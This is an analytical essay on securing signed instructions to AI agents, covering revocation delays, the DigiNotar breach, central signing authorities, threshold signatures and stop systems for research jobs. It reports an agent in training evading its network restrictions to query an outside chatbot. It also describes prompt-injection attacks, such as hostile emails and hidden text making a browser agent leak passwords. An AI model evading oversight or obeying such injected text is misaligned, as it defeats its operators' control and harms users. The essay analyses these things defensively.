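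If the draft had said that the account was new and that the only evidence was an email received that morning, a manager who signed it would have made a poor decision knowing the relevant facts. Nobody would have hidden a change from the signer, and the fault would lie in the order itself.

SolarWinds' developers could review the source code, but the company signed a compiled file that they had not read. The manager reads the finished order but not the email behind it. In both cases, the change happens at a stage the reviewer does not see.

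This is why some apparent remedies fail. A second screen would show the same false account number. A second agent reading the same inbox might well produce the same draft, just as independent builders who download the same malicious library produce matching programs. A second manager who saw only the draft could also be deceived.

Zheng and Yang's system would label the account number as coming from outside and block it until a trusted party approved it. But if the company treats the manager's signature as that approval, the deceived manager removes the block by signing.

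A useful check has to use a record that the email could not change. Before the manager signs, an ordinary program could compare the account in the draft with the one the company last used to pay this supplier. Some mismatches will be legitimate, because suppliers do change banks, just as untampered builds differ in their timestamps. When the accounts don't match, an employee would have to call the supplier, using a phone number from the company's own files and not the one in the email.

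Many orders have no such record. If the assistant drafts an order to offer a customer a refund for a late delivery, the accounts system may not show whether the delivery was late or what refund would be fair. The assistant can display the emails it relied on, but the manager has to read them. At two minutes an order, a manager who signs 50 orders a day would spend an hour and 40 minutes reading emails.

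## How long a compromised signer stays trusted

Suppose the finance manager discovers on Thursday that someone else has been signing orders with the manager's key since Monday. The company's agents will go on accepting those orders until the company decides to withdraw the key and every verifier has heard of the decision. The whole period, from the attacker's first chance to sign until the last verifier stops accepting the signatures, is the exposure window:

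exposure window = time to detect + time to decide + time for verifiers to learn

Detection is often the slowest step. On average, the malware that Zhao and colleagues studied was signed 51 days before it was first detected on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. In the 2026 DigiCert breach, finding the second infected computer also took far longer than revoking the certificates. Faster revocation would have shortened the period of trust only slightly in either case.

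### How verifiers learn of a revocation

A code-signing certificate normally contains the web address where its CA publishes revocations. The verifier can download the CA's full revocation list, which gives the serial number of each revoked certificate, the date from which the revocation applies and sometimes a reason. It can instead use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to query the CA's server about a single certificate.

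A verifier with a downloaded revocation list can check many certificates without contacting the CA again, but the list goes out of date. If the CA publishes a new list once a day, a verifier that fetched the last one just before a revocation may accept the revoked certificate for almost another day. An OCSP answer can be fresher, but the server must be available whenever the verifier needs one.

The CA signs its revocation lists and OCSP responses because otherwise anyone who controlled the network could delete an entry. An attacker could still send the verifier an old list that the CA signed before the revocation. Each list therefore states when it was issued and when the next one is due, and a careful verifier rejects a list once the next one's due date has passed.

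### Choosing the revocation date

A timestamped signature on malware can stay valid after the certificate expires, so to cancel it the CA has to revoke the certificate and choose the right revocation date.

Suppose a publisher gets a certificate in January, a thief copies the key on 1 March and the CA learns of it on 1 June. If the CA dates the revocation 1 June, everything the thief signed and timestamped before then remains valid. If it chooses 1 March, the thief's programs fail the check, but so do the publisher's own releases since that day, and the publisher must sign them again.

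The CA can also backdate the revocation to the day it issued the certificate, which invalidates every signature made with it. This is called hard revocation, and it suits a certificate that an impostor obtained, since there is usually no legitimate software to protect. Rogue Authority's *A signed PDF viewer that quietly takes orders* (2026), another analysis produced by Claude, describes a case from October in which Sectigo did this to a certificate that had signed a working document viewer with a hidden backdoor.

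Certificate authorities often set the revocation date too late. Zhao and colleagues checked 1,354 revoked certificates that had been used to sign timestamped malicious files. For 322 of them, or 24%, the revocation date fell after the earliest known abuse, which left the signatures on 2,792 malicious files valid.

A company can be stricter with live orders than with software. People expect a three-year-old program to still run, but the manager can sign a pending payment again with a new key, so the verifier can reject every order signed with a revoked key, whatever its date. The offline-signed policies described earlier are more like software, because revoking their key leaves the agents without a valid policy until the company signs another.

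### Certificates that nobody revoked

Zhao and colleagues found 11,797 certificates from publicly trusted CAs that had signed malware. The CAs had revoked 2,072 of them, or 17.56%. A 2017 study found a revocation rate of 24%, but it covered only 111 certificates, so the difference is weak evidence of a decline. One certificate from July 2013 had signed 2,089 pieces of malware and had still not been revoked. Of the 228,206 malware files signed with certificates from these CAs, 91,346 still passed Microsoft's signature checker, which included a revocation check.

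Compromised signers stay trusted partly because CAs mostly wait for customers or outsiders to report abuse. When CAs do revoke a certificate, they also tend to miss related ones. The researchers found 315 groups of certificates, each apparently belonging to one holder, in which some had been revoked for signing malware and others remained active.

In other cases the CA can no longer revoke the certificate. The researchers call these "ghost certificates", and 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates met the conditions. A revocation list needs a valid signature too, and by default Windows expects that signature to come from the same intermediate CA certificate that issued the publisher's certificate. Once the intermediate certificate expires, the CA may have no way to sign a list that Windows will accept. One large CA confirmed that this had prevented it from revoking a certificate the researchers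 reported. Its policy follows a European standard that requires CAs to destroy the keys of expired intermediate certificates.

The malware's timestamped signature remains valid after the intermediate certificate expires. Among the ghost certificates, 3,545 had an expired issuer and 411 came from CAs that had closed. One certificate from 2016 had signed a program linked to the hacking group APT27. Windows blocks that program but still accepts other malware signed with the same certificate.

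Zhao and colleagues recommend separating the revocation check from the chain that signed the software, so that a CA can replace its revocation keys independently. An instruction channel needs the same separation. If an agent may act on a standing order for three years, someone must be able to revoke it for at least that long, even if the body that certified the order's signer has closed.

### Why authorities hesitate

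In July 2024, DigiCert found a fault in one of its methods for checking that a customer controlled a website's domain. The customer had to publish a random value in the domain's records, and DigiCert had left out the underscore that the rules required before the value. The fault affected 83,267 website certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the right site. Industry rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke them all, but it took five days.

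According to *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), an incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, DigiCert notified its customers late on 29 July. The next morning it learned that one of them, Alegeus Technologies, had gone to court to stop the revocation. Other customers warned of harm to critical infrastructure. The court granted a temporary restraining order that evening, and 51 minutes later DigiCert gave up on the deadline for all the certificates.

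The company then tried to limit the delay to customers in exceptional circumstances. It had not recorded which customers these were, because it had intended to refuse every request for a delay. So many customers now claimed exceptional circumstances that its staff could not review the claims, and it gave everyone who had not yet replaced their certificates until 3 August. Some customers had mistaken the warning email for phishing, and most had no software to replace certificates automatically.

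Google's Chrome team, which decides which CAs the browser trusts, told DigiCert that the team had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. The team later agreed that customers had faced real difficulties. One critic on the bug tracker argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling anyone. That would have left no time to go to court, but it would also have cut off services whose operators had no replacement ready.

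Nobody had stolen a key in this case, so waiting may have seemed fairly safe. But OpenAI also gave users about four weeks before it planned to revoke its macOS certificate, which it was treating as compromised. A signing authority for AI agents would face similar pressure to wait from a hospital whose agents order medicines, or a company whose agents pay its staff. It could decide faster if every customer already had a spare certified key, stored separately from the first, and had practised switching to it.

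### The Defender false alarm

Microsoft made the opposite mistake on 30 April 2026, when it updated Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to detect certificates connected with that month's DigiCert breach. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that the new rule identified legitimate DigiCert root certificates as malware and deleted them from some computers' lists of trusted roots. According to Notebookcheck, the rule matched two roots present on virtually every Windows machine.

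Deleting a root certificate can break trust in every certificate that depends on it, including those of honest publishers. Some organisations mistook the alerts for signs of a real infection and rebuilt whole systems. Microsoft corrected the rule, and Hanspal wrote that updating Defender should automatically restore any certificates it had removed.

An antivirus update can withdraw trust without waiting for a slow CA to revoke a certificate, but it can spread a mistake just as quickly. Agents would need a way to receive the correction. If the order to restore a wrongly deleted root depends on a certificate under that root, their verifiers will reject it, and somebody will have to repair each machine by hand.

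### Ten thousand agents

Suppose 10,000 agents obey one signer and each takes six actions a minute, for a total of 1,000 actions a second. If the signing authority uses the full 24 hours that certificate authorities are allowed for revoking a stolen key's certificate, the agents will take 86.4 million actions before the revocation.

A much faster stop is possible when one company runs both the models and the machines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds, enough time for agents to take 35,000 actions. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system covers every job that runs a model in the company's research infrastructure. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the system cuts off output at the machines running the model, so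 a researcher's own program needs no stop function. The delay occurs because those machines store each permission briefly before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to intervene. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the company's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job did not stop for two and a half hours.

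| Period | Length | Actions by 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limit for stopping output after a decision | 35 seconds | 35,000 |
| Detection of the September incident | up to 15 minutes | up to 900,000 |
| Time taken to stop the September job | 2.5 hours | 9 million |
| CA deadline after evidence of a stolen key | 24 hours | 86.4 million |
| DigiCert's delayed revocation in 2024 | 5 days | 432 million |
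| Average time to detect signed malware | 51 days | 4.4 billion |

Most of these actions might be ordinary work, and an attacker who wants one large payment needs only one of them. But the table shows that time is most worth saving before the decision. At the pace of the September incident, cutting OpenAI's 35 seconds to zero would prevent 35,000 of about nine million actions, while halving the time before the decision would prevent several million.

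OpenAI can stop its research jobs itself, but an independent signing authority could only publish a revocation and wait for verifiers at thousands of companies to read it, unless the companies hosting the models agreed to cut off the affected agents.

### What a revocation leaves behind

When a verifier receives notice that the manager's key is no longer valid, it rejects further orders signed with that key. This does not recover money that an agent has already paid or recall an email it has already sent. The company has to find those actions in its logs and deal with them one at a time, and it may need help from a bank or a court.

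Some false orders also keep working after the company revokes the key. For example, the attacker may have signed "from now on, send the electricity supplier's money to this account", and the agent may have saved that in its memory. When the agent reads the note next month, it treats it as its own knowledge, and no verifier rechecks the signature. The company could prevent this by storing the signer's key identifier with every memory and having a program set aside any that came from a revoked key.

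This becomes harder once the agent has rewritten the order. It may have put the new account number in a list of suppliers, or passed the task to another agent in different words. A program could use the parent identifiers in Rajagopalan and Rao's design to trace everything derived from the false order, except anything the agent had copied into an ordinary spreadsheet.

A copy of an agent running on a disconnected laptop cannot receive the revocation. It may act on saved orders for weeks, then upload its results when it reconnects. The company's servers should therefore check which orders produced those results before accepting them.

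### Whether short-lived credentials help

A credential that expires after an hour stops working even on a machine that never receives a revocation, as long as the machine's clock is right. If 10,000 agents each take six actions a minute, a thief who copies the key just after renewal can influence at most 3.6 million actions before the credential expires. A one-minute credential lowers that limit to 60,000, but every signer then has to renew 1,440 times a day, and a short failure of the renewal service stops all of them.

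Short certificate lifetimes do little against an attacker who can pass the issuer's checks, as Fox Tempest did, and criminals may even prefer them. Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of the abused certificates that attackers obtained directly from CAs were valid for about one year, compared with 29% of certificates on harmless software. One-year certificates were the cheapest, and the attackers expected to lose them once someone detected the malware.

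### When the revocation service does not answer

A verifier that cannot reach the revocation service must either refuse the order or accept it without knowing whether the key has been revoked. If it accepts, a thief can keep using a stolen key by blocking the verifier's connection to the service. If it refuses, anyone who can disable the service can stop every agent without stealing a key.

OpenAI chose to have its research models produce no output if Control Room itself fails. That is reasonable for research jobs, where an interruption mainly wastes time and computing, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that controls the cooling in a food warehouse.

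Outages need not be rare. Zhao and colleagues tried to fetch revocation lists from several countries and still got no information for about 3% of the 23,252 certificates. These were abused certificates, many of them old, so the figure may be lower for certificates in current use. But a verifier that refused every certificate whose revocation status it couldn't check would have permanently refused that 3%.

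The company can set different limits for different actions. Its agents might keep reading invoices for a day without a fresh answer but stop making payments after ten minutes, since most bills can wait. The cooling agent could refuse new orders and hold the temperature at the last safe setting. With a ten-minute limit, a thief who blocks the connection could still influence up to 600,000 actions by 10,000 payment agents. A one-minute limit would reduce this to 60,000, but many brief network faults would then stop payments.

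### Forged revocations

An attacker who can forge a revocation can stop the agents without blocking anything. They could also revoke the manager's real key, then pose as the manager and urgently ask the company's support staff for a replacement. If the staff certify the key the attacker supplies, the agents will obey the attacker and reject the manager. DigiCert's customers had trouble telling a genuine revocation notice from phishing, so a false one might well succeed.

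Verifiers should therefore accept a revocation only if it is validly signed with a key reserved for revocations. A thief with the manager's key could then sign false payments but could not revoke anyone else's key. The company might still let each key revoke itself, so that the manager could revoke a stolen key immediately from a phone. A thief who revoked the manager's key would lose access too.

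The company also has to guard against mistaken or malicious use of the revocation key. Using that key could first trigger a temporary suspension that lapses after an hour unless someone confirms it. A false alarm would then interrupt work for an hour, but after a real theft, the thief could resume using the signing key if the person who had to confirm the suspension was asleep.

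## Is a central signing authority a single point of catastrophic failure?

A signing authority is a body whose signatures, or whose certificates for other signers, many machines or agents accept. A company could run one for its own 200 agents, and an industry body could run one for agents at thousands of companies. Such an authority is a single point of catastrophic failure if an attacker who compromises it can command most of those agents before anyone can stop them. The argument that it would be one has four premises:

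1. Agents obey whatever the authority validly signs.
2. Attackers sometimes compromise authorities.
3. The harm comes faster than revocation.
4. Nothing downstream checks the order.

If all four premises are true, a catastrophe will eventually happen. Making one of them false is enough to prevent it, as long as that premise is false for most agents and stays false after the attacker has taken over the authority.

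### What agents will obey

Keyfactor, which sells signing services and certificate software, recommends deciding who may give which orders before anything is signed. Its *What is Prompt Signing?* describes a central service that holds the signing keys and applies these rules. For example, the security team may sign access rules, and the engineering team may sign orders to release software. The service refuses any request for a signature outside the requester's role, so the agent never receives a valid order. Keyfactor counts it as an advantage that the agent "does not need to understand or implement authorization logic", but an agent built this way obeys whoever controls the service.

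The same page also describes a more cautious system, which checks the signature and then whether the signer may give that kind of order. A second AI then looks for dangerous content, and a person approves the most consequential actions. Keyfactor calls signing necessary but not sufficient. A customer who bought the signing service but skipped the later checks would have agents that fit the first premise.

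One objection is that each key can carry narrow permissions. Rajagopalan and Rao use policies that limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, and they also give every tool its own key pair and every session new keys that expire with it. These measures work well against the theft of a signer's key, but they do little if the authority itself is compromised, because an intruder there can generate a new key and certify it as the finance manager's. Against such an intruder, narrow permissions help only if the verifier enforces a limit that the authority cannot change. For instance, a payment agent's verifier might accept the industry body's certificates for orders to read invoices but never for orders to pay them.

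In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, an attacker could command everything from one place, which they call the control plane. It holds the registry and policy store on which their guarantees depend, keeps the logs and routes the messages. An intruder there could register a false key or loosen a policy, and the tools would accept the change. Several organisations can share one control plane, with cryptography keeping their data apart. The tests cover 11 kinds of attack, but not a takeover of the control plane.

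### How an intruder took over DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and many of the Dutch government's online services. After an intruder took over its systems in 2011, the security company Fox-IT investigated. Fox-IT's final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructed the attack from copies of 265 computers' disks.

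The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, moved from there into the office network, and on 1 July reached the servers that issued certificates. Those servers were in a room that required a hand scan and a PIN to enter. They could not be reached directly from the internet, so the intruder connected through a chain of other compromised computers, sending remote-control traffic through a port normally used for secure web browsing. According to the interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), all the certificate servers also belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak password gave access to all of them.

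DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, and an employee had to activate each key with a smartcard and a PIN before it could be used. But investigators could tell that many of the keys had been left active, because the servers kept signing revocation lists automatically. The intruder first tried to issue a certificate on 2 July and succeeded on 10 July. By 20 July the intruder had issued at least 531 false certificates, in names including Google, Facebook, Skype and the CIA.

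DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that checked issued certificates against the company's records. It revoked the ones it could find and brought in a security firm. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the intrusion, which the public still did not know about.

One certificate, valid for all of Google's sites, was missing from DigiNotar's records. From 4 August, attackers used it on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran, probably by corrupting the directory that browsers use to find websites. They could have read the victims' email and stolen their passwords. When browsers checked whether the certificate was still valid, DigiNotar's server confirmed that it was 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number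 of people, since some people share an address and others use several.

Google's Chrome browser exposed the attack. Chrome trusted DigiNotar in general, but it ran an extra check, known as pinning, on certificates for Google's own sites, and it rejected the intruder's certificate. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google help forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening, 50 days after the intruder created it.

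Fox-IT found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's CAs. The logs were on the same servers and the intruder had tampered with them, so a log with no signs of misuse couldn't rule misuse out. The intruder could also have made certificates that looked like genuine ones from before the attack. Fox-IT could rule out misuse only of the CA for card payments in shops, whose smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, most browser makers did the same, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

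### Offline roots and bigger budgets

DigiNotar's card-payment CA is good evidence for keeping keys offline, and a signing authority for agents could do this with its root key. However, DigiNotar's false Google certificate came from a lower CA, which had to be online to serve customers. An offline root would not have prevented this, though it would have made the lower CAs easier to replace. But the root key was active during the intrusion, and the investigators could not rule out that the intruder had used it. The hardware module also gave little protection, because the intruder controlled computers that were allowed to request signatures from it.

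Better funding can make the compromise of a central signing authority rarer, but the record gives no reason to plan as if it could never happen. DigiNotar was badly run. Its public web servers had outdated software, and Prins found no antivirus protection on the servers he investigated. A single well-funded body could employ better staff, watch its systems day and night and pay outsiders to attack them, which would probably have stopped DigiNotar's intruder. But Microsoft had far more money than DigiNotar and still lost a token-signing key, and DigiCert lost control of certificates in 2026. A body that could command agents at thousands of companies would also attract more capable attackers than a small CA does.

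### Revoking an authority that has lost its records

When a CA itself is compromised, it may not know which certificates to revoke. DigiNotar needed a certificate's serial number to revoke it, and had no record of the false Google certificate. After the Gmail user made that certificate public, DigiNotar had to create a second one with the same serial number before its software could revoke the first.

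On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar then reversed the rule, and from 1 September its server reported every certificate as revoked unless the serial number matched one in the company's records. Signing authorities for agents could work this way from the start, so that a verifier would accept an order only if the authority had a record of it. An intruder who could add false records could still get forged orders accepted, so the records would have to be on a separate system.

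Withdrawing trust from a whole authority is also slow, because so many people depend on it. DigiNotar did not revoke all its government certificates until 28 September, more than three weeks after the government stopped trusting the company. Most of the other public certificates followed on 1 November, except those used by the tax administration, which took extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk.

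Advocates of signed instructions propose reducing the damage by making instructions expire quickly. Keyfactor suggests that an order given in a live session should expire within seconds or minutes. This stops an attacker from reusing an old order, but an attacker who controls the authority can sign new orders with new timestamps.

Keyfactor also promotes agents' ability to check signatures offline, but an offline agent cannot receive a revocation. It recommends giving such agents a copy of the revocation information when they start, which does not help if the compromise happens later.

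Deliberate delay is a better defence for some actions. If the payment system holds every payment above $1,000 for a day, the finance manager can look through the queue and cancel the false ones, and revocation can happen before the harm does. Delay doesn't protect confidential files if the agent can publish them immediately, and it would be dangerous for an agent that has to shut down an overheating machine.

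### Checks the authority cannot change

The fourth premise is often true today. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and argued that a system should authorise each action when the agent calls a tool, instead of giving the agent broad permission at the start. The two main gaps they identify in existing systems are enforcement at the time of each call and a limit on the combined effect of many separately permitted actions, such as a hundred small payments to the same thief.

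These checks can block a harmful request even when its signature is valid. Rajagopalan and Rao recreated an attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser in which hidden text told the agent to leak passwords. Their system blocked the attack because a policy on the file tool denied access to the password files. The agent had validly signed the request, so a signature check alone would have let it through.

A central authority may control the limits on an agent's instructions as well as the instructions themselves. Suppose it signs both the $1,000 payment limit and the instruction to pay invoice 17. An intruder who can sign as the authority can first sign a new limit of $1 million and then sign the payment, and the agent's verifier will accept both. The limit protects the company only if it depends on something the intruder does not control, such as a separate offline key at the company or a rule at its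 bank.

Chrome's pinning worked because Google decided which certificates Chrome would accept for Google's sites, and nothing the intruder did inside DigiNotar could change that. The owner of a payment agent could set a similar rule that no outside authority may certify anyone to move money.

A human approver is also an independent check, as long as the approval does not pass through the compromised authority. If the authority signs the message saying the manager approved the payment, an intruder can forge that message too.

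### The comparison with unsigned instructions

Advocates of signing can reply that agents without it are already easy to hijack. The security organisation OWASP put prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. Rajagopalan and Rao note that within hours of Atlas's release, researchers showed how to make it leak passwords. Letting only one well-guarded authority command an agent looks like an improvement if anyone who can email the agent might otherwise be able to command it.

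Signing an agent's instructions does not eliminate prompt injection. Keyfactor says that signing does not cover the documents and tool results that the agent reads after it starts, which is where hostile text usually appears. A company that only adds a signing authority therefore keeps most of its prompt injection risk, and also takes on the risk that the authority is compromised. Signing helps more if a verifier also checks each action against a signed plan, as in Weng and colleagues' design.

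The two risks also differ in size. A hostile web page affects only the agents that read it, and some of those will ignore it. An order from a compromised authority could reach every agent and carry full authority. But the difference can be smaller when many agents use the same model. Wording that deceives one of 10,000 such agents may deceive most of them, and an attacker could email it to all of them at once. A mass failure of that kind could happen even without a signing authority.

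### The case against concentrated access

Computer scientists had a similar argument about encryption. In 2015, some governments wanted a guaranteed way to read encrypted messages and files. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) opposed this. Its 15 authors included Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, and Bruce Schneier.

Abelson and colleagues argued that the keys for a system that gave police access to encrypted data would be a concentrated target, because anyone who stole them would have the same access as the police. The system would also make software more complicated, which would introduce security flaws that were hard to detect. And it was unclear who would govern a system used worldwide, or how they would protect human rights. They concluded that legislators should reject the idea unless its supporters produced a concrete technical proposal and answered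 these questions.

The case against giving police a key to encrypted data does not fully apply to signed instructions. Encryption works without a key for the police, so leaving that key out removes the danger. But somebody has to be able to instruct an agent, and a finance manager's authority, for example, has to rest on a key, a password or something else a thief might take. The argument about concentration does apply to a body whose signatures every agent must accept. So does the question of governance, since companies in many countries would have to agree on who runs that body and which government could give it orders.

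NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, made a related argument in August 2025. US legislators had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill would have required technology to track exported chips and left open the possibility of remote kill switches. China's internet regulator had also summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chips allowed hidden access, PC Gamer reported.

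NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He pointed out that hospitals, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars use the chips. An attacker who gained control of a universal kill switch could stop all of those systems at once. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this position, because customers may avoid a chip that a foreign government can switch off, but that does not make the argument wrong.

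A signing authority could be more dangerous than a kill switch, because it could make agents act as well as stop. But NVIDIA objected specifically to permanent controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports that the company preferred software features that the user controls. An agent's owner would have that control if they could choose which authorities the verifier accepts and remove one after a breach, but not if the agent's maker built in a single authority that nobody could remove.

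If the owner has this choice, an intruder on the owner's computer might add a false authority to the list. But that would affect only one company's agents, whereas a compromised built-in authority would expose every company's.

### One authority or a hundred

Adding more signing authorities does not make a system safer if any of them can sign for anyone. DigiNotar was a small CA, but its false certificate for Google could work even if Google was not its customer. Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, explained after the breach that any CA could issue a certificate for any website. Browsers did not check whether a particular CA was entitled to certify a particular site, as Network Computing's *Certificate Authority Compromises Are Global In Reach* also pointed out, so every additional CA gave attackers another way to impersonate Google.

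Suppose each authority has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has a reliable estimate for signing authorities that command AI agents.

With one authority over all agents, there is a 2% chance each year that an attacker can command every agent. Over ten years the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

Now suppose there are 100 authorities and every agent obeys all of them, which is how browsers treated CAs in 2011. An attacker needs to compromise only one authority to control every agent. If each authority independently has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that none is compromised is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of losing control of every agent is about 87%.

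Finally, suppose each of the 100 authorities can command only its own 1% of the agents. There is still an 87% chance that an attacker compromises at least one, but each compromise exposes only 1% of the agents. On average two authorities fail each year, so the expected share of agents affected is 2%, the same as with a single authority. The difference is in the worst case. The chance that exactly k of them fail is

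P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k authorities from 100. Adding this up for every k from 10 to 100 gives about 0.000034. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is thus roughly 1 in 29,000.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one authority fails | Expected share of agents exposed | Chance that at least 10% of agents are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
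| One authority over all agents | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 100 authorities, each over all agents | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 100 authorities, each over its own 1% | 87% | 2% | 0.003% |

The worst case depends on an authority's scope (which agents it can command and what it can order them to do), not on the number of authorities. Adding authorities without narrowing their scope makes a catastrophe more likely, and a single authority is not a catastrophic risk if every verifier accepts its signature only for harmless actions. Keyfactor's proposal already limits scope by having each company run its own root. A compromised root could be a disaster for that company, but it would not give the attacker control of anyone else's agents.

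If better protection cut one well-funded body's yearly risk of compromise from 2% to 0.2%, the expected share of agents exposed would also fall to 0.2%, a tenth of the figure for the 100 narrow authorities. But every agent would still have a 1 in 500 chance each year of being exposed at the same time as all the others. A company that cares only about its own agents might prefer the well-funded body, because those agents would be a tenth as likely to be exposed. A government might prefer the narrow authorities, because if the single body were compromised, it would have to deal with hospitals, banks and power companies all losing control of their agents on the same day.

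The low figure for narrow authorities assumes that they fail independently, which may not be true if they share software. Suppose all 100 use the same signing program, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it. Suppose also that their other risks are slightly lower, so each authority's total risk is still 2%. The expected share of agents exposed remains 2%, but the chance of losing all of them in one year is now at least 0.5%, more than 100 times the earlier chance of losing even a tenth of them.

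DigiNotar ran separate CAs for lawyers, taxi drivers and the government on different servers, but one password gave access to them all. Authorities run by 100 different companies could be just as closely linked if they all rented their signing service from the same cloud provider. An intruder at that provider could sign for all of them, even though no agent's verifier lists the provider as an authority.

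## Dividing the power to sign

A company can prevent one stolen key from commanding every agent by requiring several keys to approve each order. It might appoint five key holders and accept an order only when three of them sign it. The number required is called the quorum. An attacker then has to compromise three holders, and the company can still issue orders when two are ill or have lost their keys.

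### One signature from several shares

In a threshold signature scheme, each holder has a share of one signing key, and the group can sign only when a quorum takes part. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) describe one such scheme, called FROST, in the technical specification *RFC 9591*.

Suppose the signing key is 7 and the quorum is two. A straight line has height 7 at position 0 and rises by 4, a number chosen at random, at each step. Its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 11, 15 and 19, and each of three holders gets one of these numbers as a share. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, but a line through only one point could have any height at position 0. A quorum of three uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real schemes keep only the remainders after division by a huge prime number, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

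If two holders pooled their shares to recover the 7 and sign with it, the computer that did this would have the whole key. FROST lets them sign without recovering the key. The shares 11 and 15 give the key as 2 × 11 − 15, and the weights 2 and −1 are public because they depend only on the holders' positions. Suppose signing a message means multiplying the key by 5. One holder computes 5 × 2 × 11 = 110 and the other computes 5 × −1 × 15 = −75. The results sum to 35, which is 5 × 7, and neither holder has seen the 7.

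Anyone who saw the 110 could still work out the share. The holders therefore each add a secret random number, say 40 and 13, and send 150 and −62 instead. These add up to 88, which the verifier can check because the holders have also published disguised versions of their random numbers. A holder must never use a random number twice, since comparing the two results would reveal the share.

Signing with FROST takes two rounds. In the first, the holders send their disguised random numbers to a coordinator. In the second, the coordinator sends them the message and adds up their answers. The result is a single ordinary signature that existing software for Ed25519, a common signature scheme, can verify. The coordinator holds no secrets and can't forge a signature, but it chooses which message to send, so the holders have to check what they are signing.

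If a dealer generates the key and hands out the shares, an intruder on the dealer's computer at the time gets the whole key. The holders can instead generate the key jointly, so that no computer ever has all of it.

### Several separate signatures

The company could also give each holder a complete key pair and have its agents accept any order with three of the five signatures. Each agent then needs all five public keys and the three-signature rule, and when a holder leaves, someone must update the list of keys for all 200 agents. With a threshold signature, the agents keep the same public key when the holders replace their shares, but the old shares can still produce a valid signature until enough holders have deleted them.

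Separate signatures leave better evidence, because the log shows which three people signed. A threshold signature looks the same whichever three took part, and it would look the same if a dishonest dealer had kept the whole key and signed alone. Separate signatures also work with any signature algorithm, including the post-quantum ones, whereas a large quantum computer could break FROST.

### Keys for different jobs

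A signer can divide the signing work among several roles, as well as dividing the key. The Update Framework is a widely used design for software updates, and its documentation page *Roles and metadata* describes four required roles. The targets role signs the list of genuine files. The snapshot role signs a statement of which lists belong together, and the timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which version is newest. The root role signs the list of keys for every role and how many of them must sign.

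The root key is rarely used, so its owner can keep it offline. Linux Pro Magazine's *Software updates and TUF* suggests a cheap laptop with its network connections disabled and a USB stick to carry keys back and forth. The timestamp key can be online, where an automated job uses it all day. A thief who took it could hide new updates from users for a while but could not make them install a false one. An early server specification for The Update Framework also advises against any single point of failure that would give access to both the targets key and the release key (the release role later became the snapshot role). Uptane, which adapts the design to vehicles, divides its roles for the same reason.

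The Update Framework is meant to protect users against an attacker who has fewer keys than the threshold. A publisher who sets the threshold for the targets role at one gets little of this protection, because an attacker can then sign a false list of files with one stolen key.

An instruction channel could use the same division. An offline root would list who may sign policies and who may sign live orders, and set how many of each must agree. The finance manager's key could then sign "pay invoice 17" but not add another manager.

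### The ceremony for the internet's root key

Computers use a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS) to find websites by name. Its records can carry signatures, and the chain of trust for those signatures ends in a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through a unit called IANA.

About four times a year, IANA holds a ceremony at a secure site in California or Virginia, where the root key signs the working keys that will sign the root of the directory for the next three months. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers from outside organisations to activate the hardware module that holds the root key. IANA tries to have at least four officers present in case one cannot take part. *Key Ceremony Roles* also lists staff who open two safes, a witness who records any departure from the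 script, and an outside auditor.

The module contains the whole key and the quorum only unlocks it, so this is not a threshold signature. The officers' smart cards stay in safe deposit boxes at the site, and the officers hold the keys to the boxes. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy. Protection therefore depends on who can open the boxes and on witnesses noticing if someone does.

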